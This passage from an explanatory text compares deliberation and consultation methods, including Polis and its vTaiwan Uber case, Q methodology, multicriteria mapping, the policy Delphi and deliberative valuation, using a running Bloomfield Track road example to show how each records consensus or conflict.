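Some newer designs give people more control over the text. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how 90 people, interviewed earlier by an AI system, would respond to each draft. Some students could also listen to recordings of the interviewees explaining their views, while the others saw only the predicted levels of support. Those who heard the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better and wrote policies that acknowledged more of them. The study is small, and the students never met the people they were drafting for, but the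 result suggests that drafters benefit from hearing people's reasons as well as seeing their predicted support.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes that a language model still write the drafts, but that each draft include a line naming the value conflicts the group has not resolved. Each clause would link to the contributions behind it, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. The proposal is a blueprint, and the paper reports no experimental results. For the Bloomfield Track, such a draft might record that the group supports a limit on tourist vehicles but disagrees about how much damage to the forest the community's needs can justify.

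## Finding statements that opposed groups both support

The Habermas Machine writes a new text for a group to endorse. Polis, an open-source web platform, instead searches the participants' own statements for ones that opposing groups both support. Activists, journalists and governments have used it since its launch in 2012, and AI developers have used it to gather public views on how their systems should behave.

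### From votes to opinion groups

The organiser posts a question and usually adds a few starting statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements, of up to 140 characters, for others to vote on. They can't reply to one another, which gives them less reason to provoke people but also means nobody has to answer an objection.

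Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain what the software does with the votes:

1. It builds a table, or vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. If someone hasn't seen a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
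2. It turns the table into a flat map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the two combinations of statements that account for most of the variation in the votes. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into clusters, called opinion groups. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one that best separates them.
4. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies these shares to give the statement a score.

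The estimate for each group is (1 + A) / (2 + N), where N is the number of votes the group has cast on the statement and A is how many of them are agree votes. The added 1 and 2 start every group's estimate at 1/2, so the first vote moves it only to 2/3 or 1/3.

Suppose 400 residents vote on the Bloomfield Track, and the software finds a group of 300 who want better access and a group of 100 who want less traffic. Everyone votes on two statements:

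| Statement | Agree in the group of 300 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the track with gravel | 270 | 20 | 72.5% | 271/302 × 21/102 = 0.185 |
| Limit tourist vehicles in the wet season | 180 | 60 | 60% | 181/302 × 61/102 = 0.358 |

Gravel gets the most total votes, but the larger group's size alone can't give a statement a high score. The wet-season limit scores nearly twice as high because most people in both groups support it.

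Strong support in one group can still make up for weak support in another. A statement with 285 supporters in the large group and 40 in the small one would score 0.381, higher than the wet-season limit, although most of the small group doesn't support it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which is the percentage of support in the least supportive group. By that measure, the wet-season limit scores higher, with 60 percent against 40.

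Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement that 80 percent of every group supports scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so an organiser shouldn't compare scores from different conversations.

### Using the same votes to map division

Polis also identifies the statements that set a group apart, partly by dividing the group's estimated rate of agreement by everyone else's. In the example, people in the large group are about 4.4 times as likely as the others to want gravel, but no more likely to want the wet-season limit. *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026) describes one of the platform's displays, which places every statement on a spectrum from consensus to division.

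The tool can therefore serve either model. An organiser looking for consensus might report only that both groups support a wet-season limit. One who accepts conflict would also report that 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other want gravel. The two reports would give the council very different impressions of the same votes.

Even a report on common ground depends on how the organiser selects statements. If the organiser picks the highest-scoring ones, they may all make much the same point. The Chamberlin–Courant rule instead picks a set of statements so that as many people as possible support at least one of them. It is a rule from social choice theory, which studies ways of combining preferences. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on this theory than by the summary from Polis.

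### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is in vTaiwan, a public consultation process that combines online discussion with face-to-face meetings. It began after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters in Taiwan occupied government buildings over a trade agreement with China. g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, built vTaiwan after the government invited them to create a better way of consulting the public.

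In July 2015, vTaiwan's organisers asked whether UberX, a service in which people carry passengers in private cars, should follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. They invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the wider public, partly through Facebook advertisements. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted almost 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements, which left 98. Excluding people who had voted fewer than seven times left 1,238 participants.

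The software found two groups, one for Uber and one against. Both supported compulsory liability insurance and fair regulation, and nearly everyone agreed that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve taxi services. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that almost all participants approved seven statements after they reworked their proposals to attract votes from the other side.

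These points set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and to review its insurance with the transport minister. A taxi drivers' association said it was willing to work with Uber's taxi service on agreed terms. In May 2016, the government promised to ratify the points of consensus. It then relaxed some taxi rules, including the requirement to paint taxis yellow.

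The dispute continued anyway. In December 2016, the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from T$150,000 to T$25 million, or about $780,000 (Fortune, 2016). Uber suspended its service for two months, then returned in April 2017 by working with licensed car rental companies (Fortune, 2017). In 2019, the transport ministry banned that arrangement. Uber had about 10,000 drivers in Taiwan by then, and The Diplomat (2019) described protests outside the presidential office. Uber's service is now a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut metered fares, according to Audrey Tang, who helped run the consultation and later became Taiwan's digital minister.

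The consultation influenced the rules, but the popular statements did not settle the central question of whether Uber was a technology company or a taxi company. In 2019, Uber was still insisting that it was a technology company. Moats and Tseng show in *Sorting a Public?* that participants had raised this question in the first weeks of the 2015 conversation. One statement called Uber an IT business, and another said it should register as a transport business. A report that gave this disagreement as much space as the insurance proposal would have alerted the government to the problem.

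The participants' agreement could still have been real, since they could all want insured drivers and fair rules without having any power over Uber or the legislature. The government didn't have to follow vTaiwan's results, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who helped set up the process, called it "a tiger without teeth".

### The "illusion of consensus"

The anthropologist Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that Polis changes the meaning of consensus from something people reach by talking to one another to a pattern that software can find in their votes. Connor warns that the results are "illusions of consensus" that separate opinions from the people who hold them and from the conflicts behind them.

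One of Connor's examples is a civic association in a small Dutch city that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, wrote that the statements labelled as consensus had "no substantive connections" between them, and doubted that "consensus" was the right word. He believes that people can reach consensus only by discussing an issue in person. The association also worried about data protection because Polis is American.

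Defenders of Polis can reply that it never promised a finished agreement. Small and colleagues call its output a map for later processes to use. *vTaiwan*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, refers to "rough consensus" and notes that the process includes meetings in person. In the Uber case, the people with most at stake met after the vote. Knowing that both groups support compulsory insurance is also useful, even if it has no connection with the other popular statements.

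But part of de la Rive Box's point still holds. Suppose 80 percent of both groups on the Bloomfield Track want the council to repair the steep slopes, and 80 percent of both want local taxes to stay the same. If the council can't afford the repairs without raising taxes, it can't do both. Participants vote on each statement separately, so the votes don't show which they would give up. Princeton Future's discussions had the same weakness. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poorly suited to ranking options, and that participants couldn't mark which statements mattered most to them.

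Popular statements can also bypass the question that divides people. On a Taiwanese government platform that uses Polis, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to punish drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse by caning. They split into supporters, opponents and people who thought caning too lenient. The statements that won broad support were about ways to prevent these crimes, and lawmakers later considered measures such as alcohol locks for cars. MIT Technology Review suggests that people had realised caning was the wrong question. Some may have, but a person who votes for alcohol locks may also want caning.

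Much of Connor's evidence concerns an experiment with a language model, so it is weaker as a criticism of Polis itself. The platform's developers gave Anthropic's model Claude data from a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and asked it to write statements likely to win consensus. One of them was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Connor objects that a local government could do little with statements like this, and nobody tested them on residents.

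The residents' own most popular statements were much more specific. They agreed by 612 votes to 29 that traffic needed to flow better, especially on Scottsville Road, and by 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it. Connor lists these statements to show how much detail Claude had left out, but they also show that people on Polis can agree on specific points.

### When vague wording hides disagreement

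In the Uber conversation, support for a statement could depend on its wording. Both groups put safety first and wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer and whether Uber already had enough regulation. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues see an advantage in letting participants write the statements, because participants can find versions that both sides accept. The risk is that a statement wins support by leaving out whatever people disagree about.

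In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) expected ambiguous statements to attract broader support, and tested whether they do. Their measure uses judgements from a varied set of readers about whether a policy permits or prohibits particular cases. For "responsible development", one case might be a tenth tour bus in a single day. If x is the share of judgements that the policy permits a case, the policy's ambiguity for that case is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion divides evenly. The policy's overall score is the average across cases.

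The researchers applied the measure to two large public discussions and found no link between ambiguity and broad support. Ambiguous wording seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The results are preliminary because language models stood in for human readers, and the researchers compared the models' judgements with people's in only one policy area. Still, the results count against the idea that agreement on these platforms comes mainly from vagueness.

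A vague statement can mislead the council even if it is no more popular than a precise one. If 85 percent of each group supports "responsible development", the organiser can add "No more than 50 tourist vehicles a day" to the same conversation. If only 30 percent of one group supports that limit, there is a disagreement about how many vehicles to allow that the 85 percent figure did not show.

### How the choice of groups changes the result

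A statement's score also depends on where the software draws the line between groups. Suppose it finds three groups on the Bloomfield Track, and a proposal has the support of 180 people out of 200 in the first, 90 out of 100 in the second and 20 out of 100 in the third. If the second and third groups vote alike on most other subjects, a small change in the data could lead the software to merge them:

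| Groups | Support in each group | Lowest support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 90%, 90%, 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Two | 90%, 55% | 55% | 0.49 |

Nobody has changed their vote, but the proposal now appears to have majority support on both sides because the people who oppose it are a minority within a larger group.

Moats and Tseng examined the Uber conversation day by day and found four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two on the third. They also point out that the participants looked more like a continuous spectrum than two separate clusters. Their own diagrams leave out disagree votes, which may make the public look less divided than it was.

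The two-group split came slightly before participants began posting more statements that were simply for or against Uber. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two groups may have hardened the division, but they can't separate this effect from those of the moderators' choices or of a question that invited a yes-or-no answer.

In the Uber conversation, the map's two dimensions captured only about 28 percent of the variation in the votes. Some of the rest was probably noise, but people who shared a minority view on a less prominent issue could have been split between groups, and no score would have revealed the view they shared. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) treats the design of maps and groups that represent participants fairly as an open problem.

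The opposite error can occur because Polis always reports at least two groups, even if everyone holds similar views. A statement can then appear to bridge a divide that barely exists. Gelauff, who studied 119 Polis conversations, also found that the published groups can't be reproduced from the votes alone, because the software builds each new grouping on the previous one. He suggests that organisers run their own analysis once voting has closed.

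For the Bloomfield Track, the organiser could recalculate the scores with three, four and five groups and see which statements keep their support. The organiser could also check support within groups that the software didn't create. In Taiwan, moderators included statements such as "I am a Taxi driver", which let participants identify themselves. If residents can mark that they run tours or depend on the track to reach a doctor, the council can see whether a proposal has support among the people it would affect most.

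## Collecting values so that disagreement stays visible

An organiser who expects disagreement to last needs to know what people put first, what they would give up for it, and why. Votes on separate statements, as in Polis, don't show this.

### Ranking statements against one another

The British psychologist William Stephenson introduced Q methodology in 1935 to study how a person sees an issue as a whole. A typical study has five steps:

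1. The researcher collects things people say about the issue and picks a varied set, usually 40 to 60 statements.
2. Each participant arranges them on a grid from "most disagree" to "most agree". In a forced sort, each column has a fixed number of places, so putting one statement at the top means leaving another lower down. The result is that person's Q sort.
3. The researcher calculates how closely each sort matches every other.
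4. Factor analysis, a statistical method, finds a few model sorts that account for most of the similarities. It normally looks for questions that people answer alike, but here it looks for people who answer alike.
5. The researcher interprets each model sort as a viewpoint and names it.

Suppose three residents near the Bloomfield Track sort five statements, with one place for each score:

| Statement | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C |
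|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the forest matters most | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Tour buses are damaging the track | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Residents need a quick way to reach a doctor | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Tourism brings in money the area needs | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Outsiders should stay out of this decision | −2 | −1 | 0 |

On this grid, the correlation between two sorts is the sum of the products of their scores, divided by 10. It is 0.8 for A and B, −0.5 for A and C, and −0.7 for B and C, so A and B probably share a viewpoint that C does not. All three might have agreed with the statement about the doctor in a simple vote, but only C puts it first when sorting.

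Lo (2013), in *Agreeing to pay under value disagreement*, used the method at a one-day workshop on climate policy in Canberra in July 2010. The 24 participants, chosen mainly for their differing views on emissions trading, heard four expert presentations and held discussions in three small groups. At the start and end of the day, they scored 22 statements from −4 to 4. Lo analysed all 48 sorts together and found three viewpoints, which gave these scores to four of the statements:

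| Statement | Managed Marketization | Strong Government | Scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia should cut its emissions considerably | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Policy should use markets to keep costs down | 4 | −4 | 3 |
| Direct regulation works better than carbon pricing | −4 | 3 | 3 |
| A change of government should not easily alter climate policy | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A poll on whether to cut emissions would have grouped the first two viewpoints together and hidden their dispute over markets. The last row shows that a method for recording conflict can also reveal agreement.

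The organiser of a Q study gets a full ranking for each viewpoint and a measure of how close each participant is to it. A participant can match more than one viewpoint. By the end of Lo's workshop, 18 of the 24 participants matched two to a statistically significant degree. The results do not show how common a viewpoint is in the wider population, because researchers choose participants for variety.

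The main weakness is that the researcher chooses the statements, decides how many viewpoints to extract and names them. Lo concedes that 22 statements may have been too few to reveal every viewpoint. Scepticism was based on just three people and favoured both markets and regulation, which Lo suggests was because sceptics thought the government was already doing enough. Lo also let participants give the same score to as many statements as they liked, so they didn't have to choose between statements. Earlier research suggests that this has little effect on the statistics, but each of Lo's model sorts gives the top score to seven statements, so it can't show which of the seven matters most.

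An organiser can guard against some of this by showing participants the model sorts and asking whether they recognise their own view in any of them. If the tour operators say that none of the sorts fits, the statements probably left something out.

### Letting each person choose the criteria

Multicriteria mapping gives participants more control because they choose the criteria for judging the options. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex and Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch UK used it in a pilot study of genetically modified (GM) crops, published as *Rethinking risk* (1999).

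The method is usually an interview. *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) sets out five steps. The participant considers a core list of options and can add others, chooses criteria, scores every option on each criterion, weights the criteria, and reviews the resulting ranking. Anyone who thinks the ranking misrepresents their view can change an earlier step, explaining why. The interviewer records the reasons as carefully as the numbers.

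Participants give each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each criterion, to show how uncertain they are. The software multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. Suppose a nurse judges the Bloomfield Track by access to a doctor, with a weight of 0.7, and harm to the forest, with a weight of 0.3. She scores gravel at 80 to 100 for access and 10 to 40 for the forest. Her pessimistic total is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59, and her optimistic total is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. An ecologist uses different criteria, the forest and the cost to the council. Their totals might be:

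| Option | Nurse | Ecologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the track with gravel | 59 to 82 | 2 to 30 |
| Keep it, with a limit on tourist vehicles | 50 to 73 | 40 to 68 |
| Close it | 24 to 37 | 78 to 98 |

The nurse's ranges for gravel and the vehicle limit overlap, so better information might reverse how she ranks them. The ecologist's lowest total for closure is higher than the highest total for any other option, so more information about the listed options is unlikely to change that first choice.

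In the pilot, 12 people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups compared six ways of growing oilseed rape, including organic farming and several ways of managing a GM crop. Their rankings differed widely. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) argues that official assessments neglect many of a technology's possible effects. Such an assessment can produce a clear answer by leaving out the criteria on which people disagree.

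Later projects were much larger. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes a European study of obesity policy from 2003 to 2006. More than 180 people in nine countries assessed the same 12 policies, along with any variants they wanted to add. Educational measures generally did well, while technological ones, such as artificial sweeteners, did badly.

The organiser receives a ranking from each participant, with the uncertainties, weights and reasons behind it. When Blanco-Gutiérrez, Varela-Ortega and Manners (2020) compared animal-based foods with plant-based alternatives, they charted each food's average ranks and the highest and lowest ranks that any participant gave it. Readers could therefore see the range of opinion as well as the overall result.

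A council that has to choose one option may find this hard to use. Coburn and colleagues say the method's purpose is to explore how the choice looks from different perspectives, "not to prescribe a particular 'best choice'". They warn against using it only to combine everyone's scores into one result. In the example, averaging the midpoints of each option's two ranges gives 59 for closure, 58 for the vehicle limit and 43 for gravel. Closure narrowly wins, although the nurse put it last by a wide margin.

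The interviews are also demanding. The times in the manual add up to between 110 and 190 minutes per person, and its instructions are written for specialists who are comfortable with numbers. The analyst then groups participants into "perspectives" and their criteria into "issues", and the choice of groupings can change the results. The manual advises analysts to try several groupings and to let participants review the interim results.

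The method also assumes some agreement at the start, since participants compare ways of reaching a "broadly shared" goal. If the council's goal is "a safer road", then before scoring begins it has already ruled out the position of people who want no road at all. Mayer and Stirling (2004) subtitled an article on GM crops "Those who choose the questions determine the answers", and that warning also applies to their own method. An organiser could ask people on all sides to agree on the wording of the goal before the first interview.

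Participants in individual interviews don't hear one another's reasons, so a variant called deliberative mapping adds discussion. Involve's *Deliberative mapping* describes panels of citizens and specialists who assess the options separately, meet in a joint workshop, and then revisit their scores and weights. This lets the two groups learn from each other without the specialists dominating, but it takes a lot of time and skilled facilitation.

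### Questionnaires that ask for the opposing case

People can also respond to one another's reasons through several rounds of anonymous questionnaires. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed this approach, called the Delphi method, in the 1950s. In an ordinary Delphi, experts answer a question and then see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons from the people whose answers were furthest from the rest. They can then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing or come close together.

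In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions production by a set amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the estimates ranged from 167 to 360. The question was factual and the experts could learn from one another's reasoning, but as with repeated averaging, their convergence didn't prove they were right.

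Murray Turoff, then working for the US government, changed the purpose of the Delphi method in *The Design of a Policy Delphi* (1970). He thought a decision-maker facing a policy question needs the best case for each option more than a group's verdict, so he designed his version to produce the strongest possible opposing views. The organisers state the issue, collect options, ask for initial positions, find out why people disagree, and have the panel assess those reasons and then reconsider the options.

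Panel members rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility. They also rate how important an argument is and how confident they are that it is valid. The desirability scale has no neutral point, so members must take a side.

Suppose ten residents rate a proposal to close the Bloomfield Track to tourists in the wet season, and five call it very desirable and five very undesirable. An ordinary Delphi might report an average in the middle of the scale, which nobody chose, and invite people to move towards it. A policy Delphi would report the split and ask each side for its best argument. If opponents said that closure would bankrupt local businesses, everyone would then rate how important that was and how likely it was to be true. Supporters who accepted the prediction but still wanted closure would disagree with opponents about values, while those who rejected it would have a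 factual question to settle with them.

Petri Tapio adapted the Delphi method for a study of Finnish transport published in 2003. Panel members said how they expected the economy, road traffic and carbon dioxide emissions to develop up to 2025, and how they would like them to develop. Tapio used a computer to group similar answers, then turned the groups into several scenarios. An ordinary Delphi would have tried to bring the answers together into one forecast.

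A policy Delphi gives its organisers a list of options, the spread of opinion on each, and arguments for and against that people from both sides have assessed. But the process may entrench positions. Someone who has defended closure for two rounds may find it harder to accept a compromise in the third, although anonymity makes changing sides less embarrassing. The organisers could also weaken an argument when they summarise it. Turoff advised having at least two people run the process to check each other's work, and on the Bloomfield Track it would make sense to choose two who disagreed about the road.

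### Making things with people who disagree

All of these methods depend on people being willing to put their views into an organiser's format. Some won't, especially if official consultations have ignored them before. Buchs and colleagues warn that powerful participants can often turn a conservation consultation to their own advantage.

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers and trade unions worked together on how to introduce computers into workplaces. Erling Björgvinsson, Pelle Ehn and Per-Anders Hillgren later applied it in neighbourhoods and connected it with Mouffe's idea of opponents who accept each other's right to defend their views. In *Agonistic participatory design* (2012), they argue that designers should create places where groups can pursue conflicting aims without having to agree on one solution.

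The procedure is less structured than a survey. The designers build a relationship with a group over months or years and bring it together with organisations that have resources or power. The participants then try out small projects while the designers watch for conflicts. In the Swedish city of Malmö, the team worked with RGRA, a hip-hop organisation of young people from immigrant families. One experiment used Bluetooth to offer RGRA's music to bus passengers on their phones. To run it, members had to deal with companies whose interests differed from their own. The project also raised practical questions for everyone involved, such as whose music passengers should hear and who should benefit from the service.

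On the Bloomfield Track, tour operators and conservationists could run a booking system for tourist vehicles for one month, and each side could criticise it freely. A resident who had never answered a questionnaire might object when the system turned away a visiting relative. The council would then learn about a conflict that nobody had thought to list.

The organiser ends up with prototypes, working relationships and a record of the disputes, but no count of how many people hold each view. That can leave a council with nothing it can act on. The results also depend on which groups the designers choose to work with and how long they stay. Even with a good prototype, a small group has little power over a bus company or a government. Buchs and colleagues report that most writers on participation now favour encouraging dissent over seeking consensus, but they add that open disagreements can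 delay conservation. An organiser who draws out a dispute should therefore know who will deal with it afterwards.

### What is a cleaner climate worth?

In deliberative monetary valuation, organisers have applied both the consensus model and the conflict model to the same question. Economists often value an environmental good, such as a clean river, by adding up what people separately say they would pay for it. In the deliberative version, people first learn about the good and discuss it in a small group.

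Organisers can then ask what each person would pay or what the group thinks society should pay. Spash (2007), in *Deliberative monetary valuation (DMV)*, notes that the group's amount differs in kind from the sum of individual values, though few researchers seemed to recognise this.

The discussion can also serve different purposes. *The Deliberative Value Formation model* (Kenter, Reed and Fazey, 2016) describes a common format, the Market Stall, in which people get to know an unfamiliar good and have time to think before naming a price. This helps individuals form a preference but doesn't require them to examine their principles. In other designs, participants try to agree on what a good is worth to society, or debate their values with no required outcome.

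Howarth and Wilson, in *A Theoretical Approach to Deliberative Valuation*, propose a design that assumes consensus. A small group discusses the values that should guide a decision and settles on an amount by mutual consent. Drawing on democratic theory, social psychology and the mathematics of cooperation, they conclude that the group's figure may differ systematically from the one economists get by adding up individual values. One reason is that a person who would pay nothing can block a proposal that requires everyone's consent, whereas in a sum that person is offset by someone who would pay a lot.

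Alex Lo and Clive Spash prefer a design that accepts conflict. They want participants to look for a payment scheme that opponents can tolerate, while each person keeps their own reasons for paying and, if necessary, their own amount. They call the result an "agreement to pay". Lo objects that an earlier proposal by Wilson and Howarth makes agreement easier by encouraging people to adopt the same values, and so loses some of the variety it was meant to include.

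Lo's Canberra workshop was a test of this second design. Besides sorting the statements, participants ranked four policies and named the most they would pay each month for the next five years to reduce emissions. Nobody told them to reach a consensus. These were the results:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People who ranked a carbon tax first | 12 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| People who refused to name a payment | 2 | 0 |
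| Average match with Managed Marketization | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Average match with Strong Government | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Average match with Scepticism | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Average match between pairs of participants | 0.53 | 0.60 |

One of the 16 ranked three policies equal first. The changes in people's average match with the viewpoints were not statistically significant, but the rise in the match between pairs was. Lo concludes that participants came to understand one another better and moved towards agreement on a policy without giving up their different values. The phrase "Medicare for the environment", which came up in discussion and compared the tax to Australia's public health insurance, may partly explain this. People could have different reasons for supporting the idea that everyone contributes to a shared service.

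However, stable averages are only weak evidence that people still differ after discussion. Lo illustrates this with two imaginary people, each fully committed to a different set of values. After discussion, each is halfway between the two sets. The average commitment to each set is still 50 percent, but the two people now have identical values. The organiser therefore has to look at individuals to find out whether disagreement remains.

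The two people who first refused to pay, whom Lo calls Mike and Nancy, show why. They thought it unfair to expect Australia to act when it produces such a small share of the world's emissions. After the deliberation, Mike offered A$20 a month and ranked the carbon tax first. His match with Scepticism fell from 0.87 to 0.58, while his match with Strong Government rose from −0.31 to 0.50. He may have agreed to pay because his values or beliefs had changed, which is what a consensus builder would hope for.

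Nancy fits Lo's argument better. Her match with Scepticism fell only from 0.90 to 0.72, and she still ranked "no carbon pricing" first and the carbon tax last. But she offered to pay A$5 a month. That could be a contribution to a common effort she doesn't believe in, or a small sum to avoid looking mean. Kenter, Reed and Fazey list unequal power and the wish to look good among the risks of group valuation. Lo acknowledges that some economists would attribute such a change to group pressure.

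Discussion did not make people more generous overall. Eight participants lowered their offers and four raised them, counting Mike and Nancy. Among the 21 who named an amount both times, the average offer fell from about A$119 to A$92. One man accounted for about four-fifths of that fall by cutting his offer from A$500 to A$50.

The workshop also had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion. People sometimes give more similar answers the second time anyway, as the two raters of Estonian texts did, so deliberation may not explain all of the rise in the match between pairs. In a footnote, Lo passed on a reviewer's suggestion to add such a group.

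The final offers, which ranged from A$4 to A$200, can also show how much depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose nobody would consent to a charge above the amount they named:

| Rule | Monthly charge per person | Total from 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays what they offered | A$4 to A$200 | A$1,972 |
| Highest equal charge that a majority accepts | A$70 | A$1,680 |
| Highest equal charge that everyone accepts | A$4 | A$96 |

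Before the discussion, two refusals would have reduced the last figure to zero. A real group working by consent might settle on more than A$96, because people could accept a higher charge than they first offered if they thought it was fair, or agree that richer households should pay more. But the figures show how a single agreed sum can hide both the person who would have paid A$200 and the one who objects to paying at all.

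Researchers have not settled which figure governments should rely on. In *Shared values and deliberative valuation*, Kenter, Bryce and colleagues say it is still unclear how official assessments should use the individual and group amounts from deliberation, whether either is a better guide to people's welfare than individual amounts given without deliberation, and whether values expressed in a workshop last. They also cite several studies in which people gave their basic principles more or less importance after deliberating, so Lo's finding of stable values may not hold elsewhere.

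An organiser can ask for both amounts and record a reason with each. Asked about the Bloomfield Track, one person might answer "A$5, but I would rather there were no charge" and another "A$5, because that is all I can afford". Both would add the same amount to the repair fund, but only the first might campaign against the charge.

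## Measuring what deliberation settled and what it left

An organiser who recorded people's reasons and choices before a discussion can ask for them again afterwards and compare the answers. A final vote leaves out most of what changed. The Bloomfield Track jury voted seven to five for closing the road, but that count doesn't show whether the five disputed the facts, put other values first or nearly agreed with the seven.

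### Agreement on values, beliefs and choices

Dryzek and Niemeyer separate three kinds of consensus, one each for values, beliefs and preferences. Each has a weaker "meta" version that people can reach while they still disagree:

| | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values (normative) | People agree on which value comes first | People accept that the competing values are legitimate |
| Beliefs (epistemic) | People agree on what a policy will do | People accept that the disputed beliefs are credible and relevant |
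| Preferences | People agree on what to do | People agree on which options are acceptable, or on what the choice between them is about |

Suppose residents near a polluted site report illnesses, but health officials find no effect in their statistics. The two groups have epistemic meta-consensus if each accepts the other's evidence as worth considering. They can then discuss precautions without first settling whether the site makes people ill.

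Meta-consensus on values is harder to reach when each side thinks the other's values are wrong. In Colorado, a mediator brought together 60 to 70 people to advise the state government on HIV and AIDS. They included people with AIDS, gay activists, and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to go on unless the group treated AIDS as a public health issue and not a moral one, while the Christians thought it was entirely a moral issue. Both sides wanted fewer people to suffer and die, but this did not end the deadlock.

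According to Dryzek and Niemeyer, the group made progress once each side realised that it would not change the other's values. They agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". The agreement included moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for the gay community, which the Christians disliked. Neither side had come to approve of the other, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home when a discussion about whether being gay was a choice seemed about to become an argument.

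Dryzek and Niemeyer don't think every meta-consensus is worth having. If activists had accepted racist values as legitimate, for example, they might have weakened the campaign against racial discrimination. An organiser therefore needs to record both that people agreed and what they agreed to accept.

### What changed in the Bloomfield jury

The Bloomfield jurors met for four days in 2000. Before and after, all twelve completed a Q sort of 42 statements about the road and ranked the five options. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, published every juror's rankings, which give these totals:

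| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: seal with bitumen | 2 | 0 |
| First choice: cover with gravel | 1 | 0 |
| First choice: stabilise the slopes | 4 | 2 |
| First choice: leave as it is | 3 | 3 |
| First choice: close | 2 | 7 |
| Prefer closing to leaving as it is | 3 | 7 |
| Prefer closing to stabilising | 2 | 10 |

Seven jurors ranked closure last at the start, and none did at the end. Of the five who still preferred an open road, three made closure their second choice. The other two ranked it fourth, ahead only of bitumen. A council that saw the full rankings, and not just the seven-to-five vote, would learn that most of the minority could probably accept closure.

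The Q sorts help explain the shift. Niemeyer and Dryzek found four viewpoints. Three were the Pragmatists, Preservationists and Optimists of their earlier article, although they now described the Optimists as putting the community first. The fourth group, whom they called Propitiatists, were anxious about the dispute and believed both campaigns' main claims, that the community needed the road for access and that soil washing off it was ruining the coral reefs below. They hoped upgrading the road would solve both problems.

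Both beliefs lost support during the four days. On a scale from −4 to 4, the jurors' average score fell from 1.40 to −0.80 for the claim about permanent reef damage, and from 0.50 to −0.67 for the claim that the track mattered for quick access. When jurors rated the statements freely, without a Q sort's fixed number of places for each score, all of them leaned towards both claims before the discussion and against both afterwards. They had considered an existing inland route and now saw the track as mainly useful for tourism. Their environmental worries had shifted from the reef to the houses and businesses that the track might bring into the rainforest.

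Six jurors' sorts matched the Propitiatist viewpoint to a statistically significant degree at the start, and none did at the end. By then, nine jurors were closest to the Preservationists and three to the Pragmatists. Only seven jurors ranked closing the road first, so at least two of those nine preferred to keep it open, despite sharing a viewpoint with others who chose closure.

The reef claim had been a reason to close the road, and the access claim had been a reason to keep it. The jury rejected both and still split seven to five, so correcting these two beliefs did not remove the disagreement. The remaining disagreement may have come from values, or from other beliefs, such as those about how much building would follow the road.

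The jurors had normative meta-consensus from the beginning, since none of the four viewpoints was hostile to either the environment or the community. By the end, fewer jurors thought helping one had to harm the other. Niemeyer and Dryzek base their account of this change in epistemic meta-consensus mainly on the jurors' discussions and exit interviews, which leave more room for interpretation than the rankings do.

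### Testing whether everyone sees the same choice

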